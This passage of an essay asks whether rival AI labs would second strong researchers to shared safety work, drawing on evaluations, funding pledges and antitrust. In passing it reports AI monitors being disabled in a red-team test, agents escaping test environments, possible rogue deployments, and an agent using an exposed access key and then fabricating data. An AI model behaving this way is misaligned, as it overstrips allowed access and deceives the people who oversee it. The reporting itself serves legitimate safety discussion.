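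About 40 people signed the paper, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The two lead authors, however, worked at the British government's AI Security Institute and at Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception.

Readers can judge the quality of the paper's argument, but they can tell little from the author list about how much each person contributed. The paper sets out a position and a research agenda, so a senior researcher could read drafts, suggest changes and sign it while taking little time from other work. A chief scientist's name on the paper is therefore much weaker evidence of a lab's commitment than a year of that scientist's work in a shared laboratory would be. The paper does show that senior people at rival labs can agree publicly on a safety problem that affects how all of them train their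 models.

### Money and credits

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. By July 2026, xAI was the only major developer of the most advanced models that was not a member, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The Forum's AI Safety Fund pays independent researchers to study the risks of advanced models. It began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors.

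The founders announced a joint total, which does not show what each company paid. The total was small compared with SEMATECH, whose members paid about ten times as much in a single year without help from philanthropists. A fund of this kind also takes none of the labs' own researchers away from product work.

A much larger commitment came in October 2026, when the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and other treatments faster. The government is providing £100 million. According to its announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and "dedicated technical support".

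The announcement gives no period for these commitments and does not divide Anthropic's figure between credits and staff time. The cost to the companies also depends on how they priced the credits. If all £200 million were credits that cost 40 per cent of their list price to supply, as in the earlier example, the companies would give up £80 million between them, less than the government's contribution.

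The new lab also cannot pay salaries with credits, so the money for the "leading industry and academic technical talent" it plans to attract will have to come from the government or from donors. In its hiring, the lab is more like MCC, which hired most of its researchers from outside its member companies, than like SEMATECH. Unlike both, it is an independent non-profit that the AI labs support but do not own.

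Google DeepMind's scientists and biosecurity experts are to work with the new lab on research projects, and Anthropic's technical support will presumably take up some of its engineers' time. But the announcement doesn't name any individuals, set a number of hours or mention secondments. If DeepMind contributed only a few meetings a year, it would be hard to show that it had broken a promise.

The subject probably made it easier for rivals to support the same lab. Earlier detection of an epidemic benefits all of them, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to show the other how it trains or controls its models. A scientific advisory committee may eventually help outsiders judge the work, but the government has not yet given details of the committee.

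### Letting outsiders in

Labs have shared information with outside evaluators that they did not share with each other. METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models, ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the unedited chain of thought, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI in its own work. Sharing such secrets with an evaluator is safer than sharing them with a rival, because the evaluator sells no competing model.

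METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to detect or shut down.

METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for this kind of work, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free use of their models. For the companies in the pilot, the main burdens were probably their employees' time, since METR thanks staff at each one for "substantial effort", and the risk of embarrassment.

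The terms of the pilot limited that risk. The companies could not veto the public report, but they could decide what METR disclosed from their private information. Any company could also have left the study before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have announced it. METR says it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

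These terms probably helped persuade four rivals to take part. They also make it easier for readers to judge the group than to judge any one member. If one company had shared much less useful information than the other three, the public might never have found out.

Other evaluations give the company more control. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. OpenAI did provide the model's chain of thought and a second version that METR calls "railfree", presumably because it lacked some of the usual safeguards. METR also lists a second risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October 2026.

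Outside researchers have occasionally worked inside AI labs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent some weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that watches the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also have read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost at once.

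An Anthropic employee suggested the arrangement, which exposed a real weakness that Anthropic let METR publish. But Anthropic gained a skilled researcher for some weeks rather than seconding one of its own.

OpenAI has since agreed to something similar on a larger scale. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements the company announced with four outside groups in November 2026.

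| Group | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Models during training runs, to find faults and check alignment |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, in two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI itself runs after training |

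(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks, and alignment refers to whether a model does what its developers intend.)

Depending on the task, these groups can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible for them. This is much more access than the 2025 exercise with Anthropic involved. It takes up some of OpenAI's researchers' time and makes leaks more likely, but OpenAI also gets help with its own models. Goodfire's staff will work at OpenAI, and their findings will be mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

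Goodfire plans to publish its findings, and OpenAI has promised further reports. Rivals can learn from these publications, though they are not part of the agreements and have promised nothing in return. OpenAI describes the work as the first phase of a longer programme. It acted under pressure, after the Hugging Face attack and after promising the White House that it would accept independent assessments.

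### Bodies still taking shape

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test the most advanced models before release. It would be structured like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers. According to TechCentral, the labs would pay for it, but independent experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, labs would voluntarily share their models with it for up to 30 days before release. This would require more of them than the mutual tests did, because the body would see models not yet on sale.

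Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed in mid-September that it was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) said the plan was for a self-regulatory body modelled on a US financial regulator. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

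Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The labs first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Nobody has said what the body could do to a lab that ignored its standards.

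By early December there was no confirmed launch, although one news aggregator had claimed otherwise. It is also unclear whether the labs would lend the body any of their researchers. If it mainly writes standards, it could manage with a small staff, but to test every leading model in 30 days it would need experts on these models, many of whom work for the labs.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promised to put controls on its own models, set up an internal team to check them, hire an external auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the work. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties.

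Most of these promises concern what each company does internally. The shared part is an agreement to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could involve detailed technical exchanges or little substantive work. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single way of testing. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to compare one company's audit with another's, even if every company does what it promised.

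The companies have at least accepted some dates. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report of 3 December carried by CNA, lists what they agreed with the White House.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

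It is easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. It will take longer to find out how much the auditor is allowed to see and whether the company assigns anyone to its internal team whom it would have preferred to keep working on its next model.

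## Would AI labs send their strongest researchers?

AI labs would probably lend strong researchers for a few weeks of work that every lab needs, but most would hesitate to lend them for a year. No lab is known to have lent a senior researcher to a laboratory it shares with rivals, so this prediction is based mostly on what a lab would gain and lose by doing so.

In the secondee example, a firm sends its strongest chemist only if its share of what she adds to the venture exceeds what she is worth at home. An AI lab's share is harder to work out, because much of the benefit of safety research goes to the public. If the public gets half of it and four labs split the rest equally, each lab gets 12.5 per cent; if the public gets four-fifths, each gets 5 per cent. A lab whose leaders care about the public may count more of the benefit as its own.

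Suppose a lab has agreed to send one person to a shared safety laboratory for a year and can choose between a leading researcher and a competent colleague. The leading researcher would produce $200 million more in safety benefits for the world, but her absence would cost the lab more. The table shows what the lab gains or loses by sending her instead of her colleague. All figures are invented.

| Share of the safety benefit the lab counts as its own | Her absence costs $5m more than her colleague's | $25m more | $50m more |
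|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Gains $5m | Loses $15m | Loses $40m |
| 10% | Gains $15m | Loses $5m | Loses $30m |
| 20% | Gains $35m | Gains $15m | Loses $10m |
| 30% | Gains $55m | Gains $35m | Gains $10m |

The choice flips at 2.5 per cent in the first column of results, 12.5 per cent in the second and 25 per cent in the third. Two labs that care equally about safety could therefore choose differently because one is about to train a new model and needs the researcher more.

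### The case for keeping them at home

Top researchers are scarce, so labs pay them highly. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, a news brief on the 2025 exchange of safety tests, describes $100 million pay packages as an ordinary cost of competing for them. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, March 2026) also mentions "ever-growing pay packages". If a $100 million package covers four years, the lab presumably expects at least $25 million a year in value from the researcher. That probably puts the lab in the middle column of results or further to the right.

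The largest offers may go mainly to people who make models more capable, but safety researchers often have the same skills. Someone who can work out why a model deceives its testers may also be able to work out why it fails at a customer's task. Her employer and its rivals can always find profitable work for her.

Researchers already move between labs. Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products". By July 2026 he was at Anthropic, according to a public letter's list of signatures reproduced in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir 2026). California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most non-compete clauses, so a rival impressed by a secondee can hire her if it makes a good enough offer. Suppose a secondment creates a 10 per cent chance that a rival hires the leading researcher, and losing her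 would cost her employer $100 million. That adds $10 million to the expected cost of sending her, and the choice in the middle column changes at 17.5 per cent instead of 12.5.

She would also take her employer's secrets with her. If she mentioned that a training method stops working on large models, she could save a rival an expensive experiment.

A lab can also benefit from safety research without lending anyone, by reading what others publish. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes publishing safety methods for other companies to adopt as part of Anthropic's strategy. Publication gives labs an alternative to secondment as well as a chance to free-ride. If the leading researcher could do three-quarters of the same safety work at her own lab and publish it, moving her to the shared laboratory would add only $50 million in benefits. Her lab would then have to count half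 of that as its own to justify a cost of $25 million.

Safety can be a selling point too. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. If it succeeds, its leading safety researchers help it win customers and recruits, and lending them to rivals gives away some of that advantage.

Some people in the industry doubt that labs need to coordinate. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that labs already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of the September news. If he is right, each lab already does most of the safety work it needs, and a shared laboratory would add little.

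### The case for sending them

Unlike a battery maker, which usually loses when a rival's product improves, an AI lab may gain when a rival's model becomes safer, because a disaster at one lab could hurt them all. Amodei argues that every leading lab should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

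Even a tiny reduction in such a risk could justify sending a leading researcher. Suppose a disaster at any lab would cost each of the others $50 billion through lost customers and emergency restrictions. If the researcher's work in the shared laboratory lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.05 percentage points, it is worth $25 million to her employer alone. But nobody can measure such a small change, so a manager who wants to keep her can easily assume it is zero.

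Labs also profess aims other than profit. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. This may be the nearest any lab has come to promising to help a rival. However, Felstead points out that the charter does not define which projects count as safety-conscious. The charter suggests only that the promise might apply once a project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

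Visible safety work can help a lab recruit. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, he says. If he is right, a lab that lends well-known researchers to a shared project could attract more researchers like them. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much recruits care about it.

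Many researchers would probably like to do this kind of work. In July 2026, employees of the leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The 1,134 signers at launch included 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They also included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and people who lead safety or alignment work at all four companies. The total soon passed 1,200, according to Fortune (2026).

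The letter is good evidence that senior people at rival labs share a concern, but signing takes a few minutes. The signers asked the government to act and did not offer to leave their teams. Almost a quarter of them signed anonymously, which suggests that some saw a risk even in signing publicly. A secondment would also take safety researchers away from the newest models, which many of them join a lab to study.

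### Some safety work is easier to staff

Labs could probably cooperate most easily on methods for evaluating models. Felstead argues that joint tests can avoid the blind spots of a single lab, and the researchers who write them don't have to reveal how their employer trains its models. They can also do most of the work at their own labs, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2025. A lab might still hold back its best test, because a test loses much of its value if other developers train their models to pass it.

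Incident analysis needs people who know what happened inside their own company. Fladgate reports that by the end of September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed that AI agents had escaped test environments, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. An engineer who has spent a month reading one lab's logs could tell another lab which warning signs to look for. This might take only a few days, so her employer would lose little of her time. Its lawyers may be more worried about what she could reveal to people who want to sue.

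Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would require longer secondments. A shared team can work on models that anyone may download, and the results are often worth publishing. But a researcher who learns how a model represents information may also find ways to train a better one, so her employer gives up more by lending her. The team would also need access to the most capable models if the behaviour it wants to explain appears only in them.

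Labs would probably be most reluctant to share research that needs unreleased models, because it exposes their technology and plans. Felstead thinks fear of regulators may explain why the 2025 tests excluded such models. Elon Musk has proposed that rivals test one another's models before release, but even an agreement might not last. Anthropic decided not to give Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before its release, although it and most other leading labs had usually given government testers access in the previous two years.

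For this kind of research, bringing outsiders into a lab may be easier than sending its researchers out. Amodei wants every leading lab to give employee-like access to embedded evaluators, who are independent specialists working inside the company. He reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. But the other labs learn only what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

### If AI agents do more of the research

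A shared laboratory may eventually need fewer people. Amodei writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* reports that OpenAI's experimental training has become more automated, and that its agents sometimes contact colleagues to fix bugs without being told to. If agents can also run safety experiments, labs could provide computing power and access to their best models instead of sending researchers.

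That would suit the labs, but agents may also make strong researchers more valuable. Suppose agents let every researcher do three times as much, both at home and in the shared laboratory. The leading researcher would then produce $600 million more in safety benefits than her colleague, and in the middle column her absence would cost $75 million more than her colleague's. Both differences would be three times as large, so the choice would still change at 12.5 per cent.

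The required share changes if only one side has good agents. If the labs keep the best ones for their own staff, the leading researcher's absence still costs $75 million more, but she adds only $200 million in the shared laboratory. Her employer would then send her only if it counted at least 37.5 per cent of the benefit as its own. If agents tripled only what she could do in the shared laboratory, the figure would fall to about 4 per cent. A shared laboratory with good access to models and computing power should therefore find it easier to get good people.

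Agents also need someone to check their work. According to Mint, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents used an exposed access key to look for historical data, then made the data up when it could not retrieve them. A similar fabrication in a safety study could lead several labs to trust a dangerous model. Access may matter more than people when a computer can check the result, as in a test of whether monitoring software catches sabotage that researchers planted. When it is unclear what a good result looks like, the laboratory will still need people who can choose the right question and notice a wrong answer.

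Labs can hold back model access as well as researchers, for example by supplying last year's model or a slow service. A contract could require them to give the shared laboratory the same models their own safety teams get, on the same day. Compliance with that rule is easier to verify than whether a seconded researcher is among a lab's best.

### What antitrust law allows

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the labs that working with competitors would attract scrutiny from antitrust regulators. American law bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these agreements, such as price fixing, and judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

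The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Felstead explains that courts must weigh the effects of a qualifying research venture before condemning it, and that partners can limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, but not agreements to restrict output, which could include a promise to delay a model. In a later article for Lawfare, Felstead describes a coordinated pause as the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

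A secondee who studies interpretability in a shared laboratory therefore runs a fairly low legal risk. The risk would be greater if she told her new colleagues when her employer plans to release its next model or how much it is spending on training. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* lists both as subjects that come closer to the legal line. The most senior researchers are the most likely to know these plans, and many help to make them, so antitrust law is a bigger obstacle for the people a shared laboratory would most like to have. An employer could keep a senior researcher out of planning meetings for a few months before and after the secondment, but it would then lose her help with planning for longer than the secondment itself.

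In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Within days, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the combination could protect them from new competitors, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He said this was his personal opinion. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, did not think OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed a waiver to talk about safety. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few large companies writing the rules behind a waiver.

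Some senators were more sympathetic to the idea and tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Most of the antitrust experts whose answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that a Supreme Court precedent may prevent courts from weighing safety against harm to competition. If so, a shared laboratory would have to show that it does not harm competition, however much safer it makes AI.

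Labs can already ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. Stanley Woodward, the official in charge of its antitrust division, said that any leading lab with a concern would get a meeting and that the department was considering new guidance. The guidance could follow a 2014 statement that companies can usually share technical information about cyber threats. That approach would suit incident analysis well but would help less with talks about release dates. Mondaq warns that private plaintiffs can still sue despite official guidance, and subscribers did sue after Amodei called for a slowdown.

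Antitrust law therefore gives labs good reason to be careful about whom they send and what those people discuss, but little reason to send nobody, especially if they have not asked for a review.

### Ways to get stronger people

A shared laboratory could request researchers by name and require their employers to take them back afterward. Labs know one another's leading safety researchers from their papers, and 867 people signed "Pacing the Frontier" under their own names. But a guaranteed job is worth less in AI than in chip making, because after a year away a researcher may return to models she has never worked with. Three-month terms would reduce this problem and make employers more willing to lend her. They would suit incident analysis better than interpretability, where a newcomer might need most of that time to learn the tools.

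The laboratory could promise not to hire secondees permanently, as SEMATECH did. The labs might also want to promise not to hire one another's secondees, but this is legally riskier, because American authorities have prosecuted employers for agreeing not to hire each other's workers. Lawyers would probably want any such promise to cover only the secondees and to end soon after they return.

An independent body that hires its own staff doesn't need an employer's permission. It would struggle to match the highest offers, since a single $100 million pay package would take most of the £100 million that the British government is giving its AI Biosecurity Lab. Some researchers would accept much less for the freedom to choose their work, an advantage Cassiman saw in laboratories with many owners. These researchers would still need access to the AI labs' models, and the AI labs may be slow to help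 a body that recruits their best safety staff.

Dividing the work among the labs avoids most of these problems. Each lab keeps its people and secrets, and can put a strong researcher on the project for two days a week. But the other labs cannot easily see whether a lab has done this, so the arrangement works best when each lab publishes results that others can repeat, as with evaluations.

Matching commitments could change the choice more than any of these. Suppose that sending a leading researcher instead of a competent one loses a lab $25 million but produces $200 million in safety benefits, and that each of four labs counts 10 per cent of those benefits as its own. A lab that is the only one to send its leading researcher is $5 million worse off. If all four send theirs, each receives $80 million in benefits and is $55 million better off. But a lab that keeps its leading researcher while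 the other three send theirs gains $60 million. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar problem with slowing development.

If each lab instead promises to send its leading researcher only if the other three do, no lab can hold back its own and still benefit from the others'. Each lab then does better by sending its leading researcher if it counts at least about 3 per cent of the benefit as its own, instead of 12.5 per cent. Matching has some precedent, since Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Matching the quality of people is harder, so the labs would have to agree on names or let an independent panel judge the candidates.

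Published staffing records would help with this. Labs could list each researcher they lend, her previous job and how many months she works full-time on the project. Recruits could then check a lab's claims about cooperation, and journalists could notice when one partner sends only junior staff. A list of names alone would help less, because a famous researcher can join a project and attend only one meeting a month. Publishing the records might also help rivals decide whom to recruit, though they probably know already.

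The most promising first attempt is probably a matched exchange of named people for about three months, to analyse incidents or develop evaluations. Each lab would give up relatively little and could stop if a partner sent weak candidates. Later exchanges could cover interpretability if the researchers who took part in the first went back to good jobs.

### What would show that labs are sending strong people

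The best evidence that a lab has sent a strong researcher would be that her absence clearly sets back its work. If the head of an interpretability team leaves for six months and someone else has to run it, her lab has made a real contribution. Other good signs are that secondees wrote their labs' most important safety papers, or that a rival lab recently tried to hire them.

It would be even more convincing if a lab left a strong researcher at the joint venture when it was about to release a model. Labs can spare people more easily in a quiet month, and a researcher who is called back whenever her employer is busy was probably lent only for as long as she wasn't needed. It would also be encouraging if labs promoted researchers who return from the venture.

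Labs are probably holding back their strongest researchers if they announce large amounts of computing credits without naming the people they will send, or if they send mostly new hires or policy staff. High turnover would be another warning sign, as would a shared laboratory that keeps rejecting candidates. If the shared laboratory hires all its researchers directly, the reason would be less clear. The labs may have refused to lend anyone good, as MCC's founders said its members had, or the laboratory may have preferred people who do not have to go back to a rival.
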